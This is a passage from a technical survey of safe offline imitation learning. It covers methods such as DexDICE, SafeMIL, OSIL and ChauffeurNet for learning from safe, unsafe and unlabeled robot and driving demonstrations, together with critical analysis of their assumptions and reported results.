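This method never maximises a divergence, so it doesn't need an upper bound on one. Seo and colleagues call the condition a *safe support constraint*. It restricts where the policy may go but not how often, so the policy doesn't have to copy the slow pace of the safe runs.

They rewrite the condition as a single equation, which requires the policy's visits to the safe region to sum to 1, and give it a multiplier λ. The rest of the derivation follows SafeDICE and ends with weights w = exp(A − 1), where

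A(s, a) = ln(F/U) + λ·1ₚ(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s)

and 1ₚ is 1 inside the safe region and 0 outside it. Being inside multiplies a pair's weight by e^λ relative to being outside. For any finite λ, pairs outside the region still get a small positive weight.

The learner must also estimate the safe region. It trains a discriminator on safe and unlabeled pairs, then sets a threshold on the resulting ratio P/U so that a chosen fraction κ of the safe pairs falls below it. This avoids estimating the mixing proportion. Seo and colleagues used κ = 0.01 for all their benchmark tasks.

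In the three-cell example, the threshold can miss the risk of skidding in the lobby. The good runs spent a tenth of their time there, on crossings that happened not to skid, so the lobby counts as safe at κ = 0.01. The policy can then copy the fast runs completely and spend 40 percent of its time in the lobby. Only a κ above 0.1 would exclude the lobby. If we again ignore the flow constraint, the policy would then divide its time as (0.83, 0.17, 0). Unlike ContraDICE, it would not cut the shared stretches.

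Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal policy confined to the estimated region never visits unsafe pairs, with high probability over the training data. A perfect discriminator gives a score of zero to any pair that safe runs never visit. If the real discriminator's error is at most ε everywhere, such pairs score no more than ε, so a threshold above ε excludes them. The proof assumes that everything in the safe runs is safe and that κ is large enough to discard the safe pairs with very low scores.

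The algorithm's policy doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because it draws actions from a bell curve, which gives every possible action some probability. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They tried replacing each proposed action with one inside the estimated region, which substantially reduced the mismatch but modestly lowered the return. Some states may have no action inside that region.

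The main comparison used 38 simulated tasks, with ten fast and ten safe runs per task and a larger unlabeled set. A method counts as safe on a task if its average cost is within the limit. The last column counts the tasks on which a method had the highest return among the safe methods, including near ties.

| Method | Safe, out of 38 | Best among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the fast runs | 5 | 1 |
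| Cloning fast runs only inside the safe region | 19 | 5 |
| Matching both distributions, with safe runs as the reference data | 32 | 9 |
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 |

Matching the distribution of the safe runs was about as safe as DexDICE but usually earned less reward, which supports the argument for restricting only where the policy goes. Filtering the fast runs and cloning what remained was safe on only half the tasks. The filter leaves gaps in the recordings, and cloning has no flow constraint to ensure that the remaining pieces connect.

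Another experiment used 114 joystick-driven runs of a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past two obstacles. Ten were fast and aggressive, ten were slow and careful, and the rest had no label. In ten trials, DexDICE always reached the goal, took 17 seconds on average and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from the careful runs took 36 seconds on average, reached the goal eight times and was too close to an obstacle 3.8 percent of the time. Ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26 percent, so the difference in speed is better established than the difference in reliability.

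DexDICE needs fast and safe runs that overlap enough for some policy to stay within both. The delivery robot's log would not meet this condition if every fast run crossed the lobby and every safe run took the corridor. The two sets would then share only the stretches near the door and the desk, with no permitted route between those stretches, and every policy that obeys the constraint would be infinitely far from the fast runs. A few fast trips down the corridor would fix the problem. In controlled tests, DexDICE performed poorly when it had only two safe runs, or when no more than 5 percent of the fast runs were also safe.

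### What each method assumes about its data

The choice among the four methods depends mainly on which labels are available and what else the log contains. A slow lobby crossing that happened not to skid is a useful test because its states and actions look the same as those in one that skidded.

| Method | Labeled runs | Main assumption | Slow crossings that didn't skid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDICE | Unsafe | Whatever remains after removing unsafe behaviour is worth copying | Copied |
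| UNIQ | Unsafe | The log contains enough safe behaviour that differs from the unsafe runs | Discouraged |
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | What good runs do more often than bad ones is worth doing more | Discouraged if more common in bad runs |
| DexDICE | Fast and safe | Everything in the safe runs is safe, and fast runs share a complete route with them | Allowed if enough safe runs include one |

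SafeDICE suits a log in which competent operators sometimes break a rule. If the log also contains runs that circled near the loading door, SafeDICE will copy them because they don't resemble the flagged runs. UNIQ might even favor them. A single good run gives ContraDICE a training signal to leave the door, and DexDICE gets that signal from its fast runs.

UNIQ and ContraDICE can discourage a dangerous choice even when it often turns out well. SafeDICE copies that choice as often as it appears in the safe runs, and DexDICE may copy it as often as it appears in the fast runs. A building manager who worries most about skids might therefore accept UNIQ's lower delivery rate. With DexDICE, the manager would do better to remove every lobby crossing from the safe set before training, including those that turned out well.

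SafeDICE, UNIQ and ContraDICE also treat the harmless parts of a negative run, such as the departure from the loading door, as behaviour to avoid. SafeDICE can correct this if its densities are accurate, because the harmless parts also appear in the safe part of the log. UNIQ has no such correction, and ContraDICE has only a partial one.

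## Turning trajectory labels into a cost for each step

The building manager flags whole runs, but a policy chooses one action at a time. In a lobby run of eight steps, perhaps two are on wet floor, and the flag doesn't show which two.

A natural model treats a run as safe only if every step is safe, so the probability of a safe run is the product of the probabilities for its steps. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, start from this model but find it hard to train because the product becomes tiny over long runs. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99 percent probability of being safe, the product is 0.00004. They instead give every step the label of its run and train an ordinary classifier on those labels. A step gets a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe runs than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise.

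They prove that this rule can only overestimate the cost, so a policy that stays within the limit under the learned cost also does so under the true cost. The proof assumes that an unsafe step always leads to an unsafe label. Suppose somebody had labeled every run in the delivery robot's log, which doesn't record skids. The robot skidded in all 60 fast lobby crossings, so those would get a cost of 1. It skidded in only 90 of the 440 slow crossings, so those would get a cost of 0 despite the risk.

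### Bags of runs

In *multiple-instance learning*, instances are grouped into *bags*, and only the bags have labels. A bag is positive if at least one instance in it is positive. The obvious choice is to treat a run as a bag and its steps as the instances. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) does this to recover rewards.

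SafeMIL, which Burnwal and colleagues published in the 2026 proceedings of the AAAI conference, makes each instance a whole run, and a positive instance is a safe one. A bag of K runs drawn from the flagged set contains no safe run. With a mixing proportion of η, a bag of K unlabeled runs contains at least one safe run with probability

1 − η^K

An unlabeled run may be just as unsafe as a flagged one, so comparing bags of runs is more reliable than comparing single runs. If 30 percent of the unlabeled runs are safe, a bag of 10 contains at least one safe run with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97.

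A neural network assigns each pair a cost c between 0 and 1, and the score of a bag B is the average discounted cost of its runs:

S(B) = (1/K) Σ_runs Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)

Training draws a flagged bag and an unlabeled bag and minimises

−ln [ exp(S_flagged) / (exp(S_flagged) + exp(S_unlabeled)) ]

The fraction is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which turns two scores into the probability that the first ranks higher. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the flagged bag scores 2 points higher.

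It is possible to work out which cost this favours. As the bags grow, their scores approach averages over the visitation distributions N and U of the unsafe and unlabeled runs, so the lead approaches

(1/(1 − γ)) Σ [N(s, a) − U(s, a)] c(s, a)

The lead is largest when c is 1 wherever N exceeds U and 0 wherever N is less than U. By the mixture identity, N − U equals (1 − η)(N − P), where P is the distribution of the safe runs. The ideal cost is therefore 1 on the pairs that unsafe runs visit more often than safe runs do, and the learner doesn't need to estimate η.

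In the robot's log, slow crossings make up 60 percent of the flagged runs and 44 percent of the unlabeled ones. SafeMIL compares these shares, so it gives slow crossings a cost of 1, the same as fast crossings. Chirra and colleagues' rule gives slow crossings a cost of 0 because it compares numbers of appearances, and neither cost measures how dangerous a step is.

SafeMIL then clones the unlabeled runs, giving each the weight

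w = exp(−C/β)

where C is the run's total discounted cost and Burnwal and colleagues set β to 0.5. A run with two steps of cost 1 and no other cost gets a weight of about 0.02, while a run with no cost gets 1. A network rarely outputs exactly zero, though, and small costs add up. At 0.1 per step, ignoring the discount, an 8-step run gets a weight of 0.20 and a 14-step run 0.06. This could hurt the delivery robot, whose safe route is the longer one.

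Training uses pieces of 5 or 10 steps instead of full runs to save computation. Some pieces of a flagged run are safe, but in a large bag, pieces of flagged runs should still have a higher average cost than pieces of other runs. On one task, single steps worked about as well as longer pieces, which makes sense because the score ignores the order of the steps.

### When unsafe runs differ in cost

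In their main theorem, Burnwal and colleagues state that the flagged bag has the higher score with the same probability, 1 − η^K, provided that unsafe runs have similar costs. This is correct if all unsafe runs cost exactly the same and safe runs cost less, because one safe run is then enough to lower the unlabeled bag's score below the flagged bag's.

Now suppose that safe runs cost 0 and unsafe runs are equally likely to cost 1 or 5. With 10 runs per bag and 30 percent safe runs, the flagged bag has the higher true cost only 82 percent of the time, instead of 97. Larger bags average out these differences in cost, and with 128 runs per bag, the size in Burnwal and colleagues' experiments, the figure is above 99.9 percent.

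Larger bags can make things worse if the flagged runs are milder than the unsafe runs nobody flagged. Suppose safe runs cost 0, the manager flags only small skids near the desk, which cost 1, and the unflagged unsafe runs cost 2 on average. The unlabeled runs, 70 percent of which are unsafe, then average 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so larger bags make it more certain that the unlabeled bag has the higher true cost. To avoid this, the flagged runs must cost on average at least 70 percent as much as the unflagged unsafe ones.

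The experiments avoided this problem. Burnwal and colleagues took the unsafe runs from the quarter of the data with the highest cost and the safe runs from the quarter with the lowest, and left out the rest. The average cost of the unsafe runs was 7 to 27 times that of the safe ones.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks, each with 50 flagged and 200 unlabeled runs. Three robots had to move fast without breaking a speed limit, and a simple wheeled robot had to circle, reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The baselines were plain cloning, SafeDICE, discriminator-weighted cloning, and a method that learns to prefer unlabeled runs to flagged ones. The table shows how much more cost each policy incurred than a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs.

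| Task | Plain cloning | Best baseline | SafeMIL | Reported ratio of best baseline to SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 5.54 |
| Swimming | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 5.97 |
| Four-legged walking | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 29.88 |
| Circling | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 0.12 |
| Reaching goals | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 1.86 |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 | 0.51 |

Burnwal and colleagues' headline result is that SafeMIL is 3.7 times better than the best baseline. This figure is the median of the last column, the midpoint between 1.86 and 5.54, so no task improved by that factor. It also compares how much each method's cost exceeds the reference policy's, rather than total costs. If the reference policy for four-legged walking had a cost of 10, the baseline's cost would be 35.7 and SafeMIL's would be 10.9, a ratio of 3.3 instead of 29.88. On the button task,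 both excess costs are negative, so their ratio has no clear meaning.

The reference is also a weak standard of safety. It uses the COptiDICE method, which kept the cost within the limit on only two of fifteen tasks in a comparison in *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026). The better evidence for SafeMIL is the large drop in cost on all three speed-limit tasks, with returns close to the reference's. On the circling task, the preference method was far safer.

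The effect of bag size was less clear than the theorem suggests. On the swimming task, larger bags lowered the cost until it levelled off, but on the goal task, bag sizes of 1 and 8 were slightly safer than larger ones.

### Learning a long-run cost

SafeMIL can only choose among recorded runs. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) also uses the learned cost to change individual decisions. It no longer assumes that the unlabeled runs are either clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and allows them to have any level of cost as long as they earn high rewards.

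OSIL's cost model has two parts. An encoder turns each state-action pair into a vector z of length 1, and a linear layer turns z into a cost between 0 and 1. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on single pieces of runs, which should make a flagged piece cost more in total than an unlabeled one. It adds a *contrastive loss*, which for step t in a piece of H steps is

−(1/(H − 1)) Σ ln [ exp(zₜ · zₜ′ / ρ) / Σₖ exp(zₜ · zₖ / ρ) ]

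The outer sum covers the other steps t′ in the same piece, the inner one covers every step k in the training batch, and ρ is a constant. The loss is small when steps from the same piece have similar vectors and steps from different pieces don't. Neighbouring steps therefore get similar costs. Averaged over all six tasks, removing this loss made the policies less safe, though the loss didn't help on the swimming task.

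OSIL then learns the long-run cost Q of taking an action and following the policy π afterwards:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, π(s′))]

This helps decide whether the skid or the turn into the lobby should get the cost. Suppose the model assigns a cost of 1 to a skid, and a skid occurs three steps after the turn in three out of ten crossings. With γ = 0.99, the turn has a long-run cost of 0.3 × 0.99³, or about 0.29, even if its immediate cost is zero.

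The learner has no rewards, so it relies on the assumption that the operators' policy μ earns high rewards. Burnwal and colleagues prove that the expected reward J of any other policy satisfies

J(π) ≥ J(μ) − (2ε/(1 − γ)) √( max over s of D(μ(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)) )

where ε is the largest difference, under π, between the value of an action and the value of the state where the robot takes it. A policy close to μ in every state therefore can't do much worse. The numbers are weak, though. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and a maximum divergence of 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 20, and the robot's best delivery earns only 12. If the policy never enters the lobby where the operators sometimes did, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

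Checking the maximum over all states is impractical, so OSIL replaces it with the average over the unlabeled data. Minimising that average is the same as behaviour cloning. The OSIL paper argues that large differences in rarely visited states do little harm because the agent seldom reaches them. This is true of the operators' policy, but OSIL deliberately changes where the agent goes. If operators seldom used the corridor, a policy that avoids the lobby will spend much of its time in states that have little weight in the average.

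The policy is trained to minimise

−E_U[ln π(a|s)] + λ E₀[Q(s, π(s))]

where E_U averages over the unlabeled data and E₀ over starting states. Suppose half the logged runs cross the lobby, which costs more in the long run than the corridor. If λ times this extra cost is 1, the best policy crosses on 29 percent of trips, and if it is 10, on 5 percent. The share never reaches zero because the cloning term penalises a policy heavily for ruling out an action in the log.

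The penalty weight λ adapts during training:

λ = λ₀ / mean[ exp(Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s))) ]

λ is 2.7 times λ₀ when the long-run cost of the policy's first actions is 1 higher than that of the logged actions, and 0.37 times λ₀ when it is 1 lower. The formula has no cost limit, so it pushes the policy to be safer than the log but doesn't ensure that the policy is safe enough. Burnwal and colleagues set λ₀ to 0.01 on the speed-limit tasks and 0.005 on the others. On the circling task, the results were sensitive to λ₀, but the adaptive penalty produced safer policies than a fixed one.

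### Tests of the learned cost

The OSIL experiments used the same six tasks and the same kinds of baseline, but did not include a comparison with SafeMIL. The unlabeled data included every run with more than half the maximum reward, regardless of its cost. The 50 flagged runs came from the 30 percent with the highest cost.

The reported improvement of nearly 2.8 times over the best baseline uses average results across the six tasks. Cost is scaled so that 0 is the cost of a reference policy and 1 is the highest cost of any run. The ratio doesn't show how safe the policies were, because average scores of 0.05 and 0.14 would give the same ratio as 0.2 and 0.56. It also can't be compared with SafeMIL's 3.7, because the data, the reference policy and the averaging all differ.

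SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most tasks. Burnwal and colleagues attribute this to the runs of intermediate cost, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the SafeMIL experiments had no such runs and SafeDICE still clearly improved on cloning only in two-legged walking and circling.

To check the cost model, OSIL was also trained with the true cost. This made almost no difference on the three speed-limit tasks but led to a better policy on the circling task. On the goal and button tasks, the learned cost produced low-cost policies that earned less reward, which suggests that it also discouraged some harmless behaviour.

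A second check compared the predicted total cost of each unlabeled run with its true total. The predictions were good on three tasks and partly right on the swimming, goal-reaching and button-pressing tasks. But a model can get the total right while assigning the cost to the wrong steps, so this check is only weak evidence that the cost of each step is right.

OSIL tolerates some wrong flags. On the circling task, it still beat every baseline when 20 percent of the flagged runs were random draws from the unlabeled data, though its performance fell as the share rose to 50 percent. The formula for large bags suggests that random errors make the ideal cost harder to estimate but don't change it. If a share m of the flags is random, the difference between the flagged and unlabeled distributions shrinks from N − U to (1 − m)(N − U) but keeps its sign. Errors that follow a pattern, such as flagging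 only small skids, can change the ideal cost.

OSIL also needs flagged runs in which the agent did the task well. When Burnwal and colleagues built the flagged set from runs with high cost and low reward, no method learned a safe policy on either task they tried.

### Steps that accompany a violation

Suppose 60 percent of the unsafe runs leave by the side door but only 20 percent of the safe ones do, because the operator who likes the lobby also likes that door. SafeMIL's ideal cost at the door is then 1 because unsafe runs visit it more often, even though the floor there is dry. A safe corridor run with two steps at the door gets a weight of about 0.02, so the learner nearly discards the runs that show how to leave safely that way.

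Chirra and colleagues' rule and OSIL's cost model can both make the same mistake. OSIL's contrastive loss also spreads cost to neighbouring steps. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found a similar problem with rewards learned from comparisons. Irrelevant features made the learned rewards worse, and policies trained on those rewards could score well on them but badly on the true reward.

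Adding up step costs contributes to this because it gives every step in a run the same credit. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, studied language models that solve mathematics problems, where the label shows only whether the final answer is right. Scoring each solution by its worst step alone failed because the model learned to make useful predictions only at the end. They therefore use a weighted average of the step scores, with higher weights for steps that already look wrong. This method found the first error more accurately than existing methods trained without step labels. The weighting concentrates the blame on fewer steps, but in the robot's case it could still wrongly blame the side door.

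*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses the order of the steps in a run to assign each step a cost. Each run in the data is labeled as safe or with the time of its first violation. A network predicts from the run so far whether it will end in a violation, and each step's cost is the change in that prediction. If half the robot's runs enter the lobby and 30 percent of those skid, the prediction starts at 0.15, rises to 0.30 when the robot turns into the lobby and reaches 1 when it skids. The turn then has a cost of 0.15 and the skid 0.70. The method cut violations roughly fivefold in simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. However, Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the costs capture statistical associations, not causes. For example, if runs from the side door skid more often, leaving by that door raises the prediction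 and therefore has a cost too.

Haroon and Fleming point out that comparisons between pieces of runs determine only the totals, so two networks can fit the same comparisons but score individual steps differently. In their tests, the most extreme 1 percent of steps overlapped by between 39 and 92 percent across separately trained networks. Yet when they reweighted individual actions using the exact cost of each step, the resulting policies had costs of 235 and 169 on two speed-limit tasks, against a cost limit of 20, while the learned scores gave safe policies. They attribute this to the learned scores spreading cost to the steps around a violation.

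They also show how reweighting single steps can fail. Suppose 20 percent of operators always act safely and the rest act safely at each step with probability 0.7. Overall, 76 percent of actions are safe, so a policy cloned from all the runs gets through 14 steps without an unsafe action only 2 percent of the time, although at least 20 percent of the recorded runs did. Choosing whole runs preserves the careful operators' behaviour. Choosing them by a learned score kept the cost within the limit on 12 of 15 tasks, the same number as cloning only the runs that were truly within the limit.

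This supports SafeMIL's choice to weight whole runs, though Burnwal and colleagues compared weighting runs with weighting steps on two tasks and found little difference. Errors in the step costs also matter less when the learner only adds up the costs to rank runs, but a planner that has to find a new route from the side door needs to know which steps were dangerous.

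## Making unsafe examples when real failures are rare

The methods so far need some unsafe runs in the log, but these are rare in driving logs. The self-driving car company Waymo explained in *Learning to Drive* (2018) that nobody wants expert drivers to climb kerbs or nearly hit something just to show a neural network how to recover. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) puts safety-critical interactions at less than 0.03 percent of driving time, which is less than 26 minutes in 60 days of non-stop driving.

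Cloned policies tend to drift away from their training data, and expert logs contain few examples of recovery because experts stay near the centre of the lane. Seyam and colleagues tested two driving systems in simulated near-collisions. SparseDrive had a collision rate of 28.0 percent and DiffusionDrive 37.5 percent. In about 96 percent of the crashes, the system had detected the other car, so detection usually wasn't the problem.

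### ChauffeurNet

The best-known early attempt to make up for the shortage of real failures is *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a driving network trained at Waymo on about 26 million examples from 60 days of expert driving. It predicts the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart, from a drawing of the scene from above. The drawing shows the road, the traffic lights, the planned route, other road users as boxes and the car's own past positions. Because the input is a drawing, the researchers could move the car within it without faking a camera image.

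To create a perturbed example, they took a recorded stretch of driving, shifted the car's position at the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the original start, the new midpoint and the original end. The first half of this path became the car's past, in which it left its lane position. The network had to predict the second half, in which the car returned. They threw out paths too sharp to drive, but kept those that hit another vehicle or left the road. They gave perturbed examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

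This procedure produces two different kinds of data. If the way back is clear, the example shows how to recover from an error, and the network should copy it. If the way back runs through a parked car, the example shows the error itself, and copying it would teach the network to crash. Bansal and colleagues therefore added losses that penalise bad outcomes directly. The collision loss for each predicted position is

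(1/n) Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y)

where n is the number of pixels in the drawing, B is the predicted probability that the car covers a pixel, and O is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. A similar loss covers pixels off the road, and another keeps the car on the shape of the target path.

The collision loss depends on the perturbations because recorded drives contain no collisions, so a network that copies them well soon produces no overlap to penalise. But when a perturbed example ends in a crash, the imitation losses train the network to copy the crash while the collision loss trains it to avoid crashing. To weaken the effect of the imitation losses, the researchers switched them off on a random half of the examples, a technique they call *imitation dropout*.

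They also hid the car's past positions in half of the examples. Otherwise the network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the past positions showed the car already slowing down, as they always do in expert driving. When driving on its own, the network would then never start to slow down and would drive through the stop sign.

The table shows how five versions did in two simulated situations, with 20 variations of each. In one, the car started out of position on the approach to a bend. In the other, it had to get past a parked car.

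| Version | Recovered its position | Hit the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, with past positions hidden in half the examples | 0% | About half |
| The same, plus perturbed examples | 50% | About half |
| The same, plus the extra losses | 50% | About half |
| The same, with half the weight on imitation | 100% | About half |
| Full weight, with imitation dropout | 100% | 10% |

Perturbed examples alone raised recovery from none to half, which is good evidence that it helps to show a learner how to recover. The evidence for showing it the error is weaker, because adding the collision loss made little difference to the parked-car test until imitation dropout was also used. It is odd that dropout would explain the improvement. Switching imitation off half the time gives it the same average weight as halving it, so the dropout and half-weight versions minimise the same expected loss. The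 gap between them must come from how randomness affects training, or partly from chance, since 10 percent is two runs out of 20. The half-weight version did better when the car came up behind a slow vehicle. In the two hardest of those cases, the dropout version tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road.

Pure cloning predicted the experts' paths more accurately than the final version but drove much worse, so choosing a network by its similarity to the experts would have meant choosing the wrong one. The final network also drove a minivan on a private test track, handling bends, turns and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planners. Recent work such as *DriveSafer* (2026) still uses losses of this kind. Researchers at Waymo have since combined imitation with reinforcement learning on simple rewards, as Lu, Fu and colleagues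 describe in *Imitation Is Not Enough*.

### Ranking by noise

A learner can also make its own bad examples by adding noise to the behavior it has learned. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces a method for this called D-REX. It clones a policy from a few demonstrations, then runs the clone at different noise levels, where the noise level ε is the probability of replacing the chosen action with a random one. Runs with more noise rank below runs with less. A network learns a reward from these rankings, using the Bradley-Terry loss that SafeMIL uses for costs, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to earn a high reward.

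Like the comparisons in Xie and colleagues' method, each ranking restricts the reward weights to a halfspace. Brown and colleagues prove that if the halfspaces were random, about seven would eliminate 99 percent of the possible rewards. Rankings by noise aren't random, since they all come from disturbing the same policy.

In two simulated movement tasks and seven Atari games, D-REX beat the best demonstration in every case but one. In the best of three training runs, it scored 77 percent higher than the best demonstration for a hopping robot and more than five times as high for a simulated cheetah. The exception was Pong, where D-REX averaged −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. In Q\*bert, it scored 22,544, compared with 850 for the best demonstration, by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

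The method assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. This held closely in the tasks Brown and colleagues checked, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that it may fail in more complex ones. A more basic problem for safety is that noise produces poor demonstrations rather than unsafe ones. Suppose every demonstration takes the delivery robot across the wet floor in the lobby. With more noise, the robot wanders and crosses less often, so the highest-ranked runs cross wet floor most often. The learned reward will then favour driving on wet floor.

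### Negatives where other people will be

To get examples of danger, the designer has to add some knowledge of what is dangerous. Liu, Yan and Alahi (2020), in *Social NCE*, use the fact that two people can't occupy the same place. For a robot moving through a crowd, they look up where each other person will be a few moments later and place eight negative points in a circle around that position. The robot's own recorded position at that moment is the positive point. A network encodes the robot's observations as a vector q and each point as a vector k, and training minimises

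−ln [ exp(q · k₊ / τ) / Σ exp(q · k / τ) ]

where k₊ is the positive point, the sum covers all the points, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when the observations match the robot's real future and not the collisions. This changes the network's internal description of the scene, while ordinary cloning still trains the action.

With 5,000 demonstrations in a simulated crowd of five people, the method cut the collision rate from 11.1 percent to 3.4 percent without lengthening the trips. Placing negatives at random raised the rate to 18.6 percent. Most random points are good places to go, so treating them as bad penalises sensible alternatives. Negatives one step ahead had no effect, while those three steps ahead lowered the rate to 5.8 percent, presumably because one step leaves too little time to react.

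Liu and colleagues argue that penalties like ChauffeurNet's become useless once the network fits its data. This is true of the collision loss alone, but ChauffeurNet also trains on perturbed examples to prevent it.

### Dangerous scenes with safe answers

Newer driving systems take camera images, so a synthetic near-crash has to look real. Some researchers rebuild recorded scenes in a renderer. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) moves the car off its recorded path, lets the surrounding traffic react, and computes a good path from the new position. It discards any perturbation that ends in a collision or takes the car off the road, whereas ChauffeurNet kept these errors. Adding these scenes raised the scores of three kinds of planner, by up to 8.6 points out of 100 on a set of difficult scenes.

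Seyam and colleagues instead search for situations in which one particular planner crashes. Rendering one scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, too long to repeat at every step of a search. They therefore copy the part of the planner that chooses a path and feed the copy a map of the scene instead of video. The search adjusts another car's steering and acceleration until that car meets the path that the copy predicts, and keeps attacks that differ in angle and timing. A solver then looks for an escape path that clears the attacker by 4 metres after a one-second delay. If there is none, they discard the attack as unavoidable, as they did with 15 percent of attacks. They then render 50 scenes and train the planner to follow the escapes.

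The comparisons in the table used the same number of scenes and the same renderer, a learned video generator.

| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive collisions | DiffusionDrive collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recoveries from perturbed positions | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars, with escapes | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near-collisions, with the recorded path as the answer | 19.1% | 38.8% |
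| Attacks on this planner, with escapes | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Training on recoveries from the car's own errors helped only a little, because the tests involve somebody else's errors. The choice of attack mattered a great deal. DiffusionDrive still crashed in 30.8 percent of tests after training on attacks designed for SparseDrive.

The crash in this training data only determines which situation the planner practises. The planner copies a safe path, so none of the data is a negative demonstration in the sense used so far. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) likewise restricts its attacks to those that a rule-based driver with perfect perception can survive. When a generator can supply a good response to a dangerous situation, the learner may have less need to see examples of bad responses.

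### Unsafe paths as negatives

Other recent methods do train on the bad answer. Most use NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings, in which a planner proposes a four-second path and a program scores it. The original score, which has a maximum of 100, multiplies the scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area by a weighted average of the scores for progress, time to collision and comfort.

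*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first trains a policy on a mixture of similarity to the human path and the program's score. It then samples 1,024 candidate paths for a scene and selects the best as the preferred path. The rejected path is the one closest to the human's among those with a very low score. Further training raises the probability of the preferred path relative to the rejected one.

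The pairs raised the benchmark score from 88.8 to 90.0 and the no-collision score from 97.9 to 98.5. Pairing the best candidate with the worst, instead of with a near miss, gave a benchmark score of 89.3. That fits Winston's idea that near misses teach the most, but the no-collision score was almost the same, at 98.4. The near misses mainly helped the car stay on the drivable area and make progress. *RefineDrive* (2026) used failure-guided training and reached 91.7 overall and 98.7 on the no-collision score, but its model was much larger, so the difference can't be attributed to the failures.

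Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, published in November 2026, push a planner directly away from unsafe paths. For each scene, their method NegWAM searches a list of about 16,000 paths for those that average between 0.3 and 1 metre from the expert's path but score zero. If a is the distance from the expert's path to an unsafe one, and d the distance from the planner's path to the same one, the penalty is

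max(0, 0.9a − d)

For an unsafe path 0.8 metres from the expert's, the planner gets a penalty of 0.22 if it comes within half a metre of the unsafe path, and none beyond 0.72 metres. The penalty therefore stops before it can push the planner away from the expert, which avoids the problem of maximising an unbounded distance. *ReWorld* (2026) uses a repulsive term without such a cutoff and keeps its weight low instead. *DriftParking* (2026) creates negative examples for automated parking by bending the expert's path while keeping both ends fixed, much as ChauffeurNet did, but pushes the planner away from the bent paths.

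NegWAM also trains the network to score the expert's path above the unsafe ones, given the scene. On NAVSIM's difficult scenes, under a newer version of the score, the planner initially scored 37.7. Further training without negatives raised this to 38.2. Training with the penalty alone raised it to 39.1, with the scoring task alone to 38.8, and with both to 40.4, so most of the improvement came from the negatives.

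The gain came mostly from staying within the drivable area, where the scores rose from 88.7 to 94.4 in the original scenes and from 75.8 to 78.0 in the simulated follow-ups. The no-collision scores fell slightly, from 96.8 to 96.6 and from 79.5 to 79.2. An unsafe path within a metre of the expert's may often clip the edge of the road, which would explain the pattern. Zhang and colleagues chose their settings using the same scenes they report results on, because the benchmark has no separate set for tuning.

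### Are the synthetic failures realistic?

A learner could become good at surviving invented dangers and still handle real ones badly. Random sideways shifts of the car don't cause real crashes, and few drivers meet someone who is trying to hit them. Seyam and colleagues reply that their attackers obey the physics of steering and stay on the road. They acknowledge that each scene has only one attacker and no pedestrians or cyclists, and that their copy of DiffusionDrive misses nearly half of the real planner's collisions.

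Testing on dangers that the researchers didn't design would be a stronger reply. In HUGSIM, a simulator that Zhang and colleagues did not train on, NegWAM raised the overall score from 27.2 to 30.6, but the gain was all in the easy scenes. The score fell from 16.1 to 14.2 in the hard scenes and from 12.6 to 10.8 in the extreme ones, where synthetic failures should help most. Seyam and colleagues' training left collision rates about the same on ordinary recorded driving. None of these experiments measured accidents on public roads.

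Using real failures avoids the problem where they are easy enough to collect. *CARF* (2026) trains on recorded failed demonstrations rather than altered successes. For the delivery robot, a simulated skid is only as accurate as the estimate of how slippery the floor is. But the designer can simulate the same crossing a hundred times, which isn't possible with a log. If 30 runs end in a skid, the designer can label the decision to cross as risky in all 100, including the 70 without a skid.

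### Can the learner recognise the synthesis?

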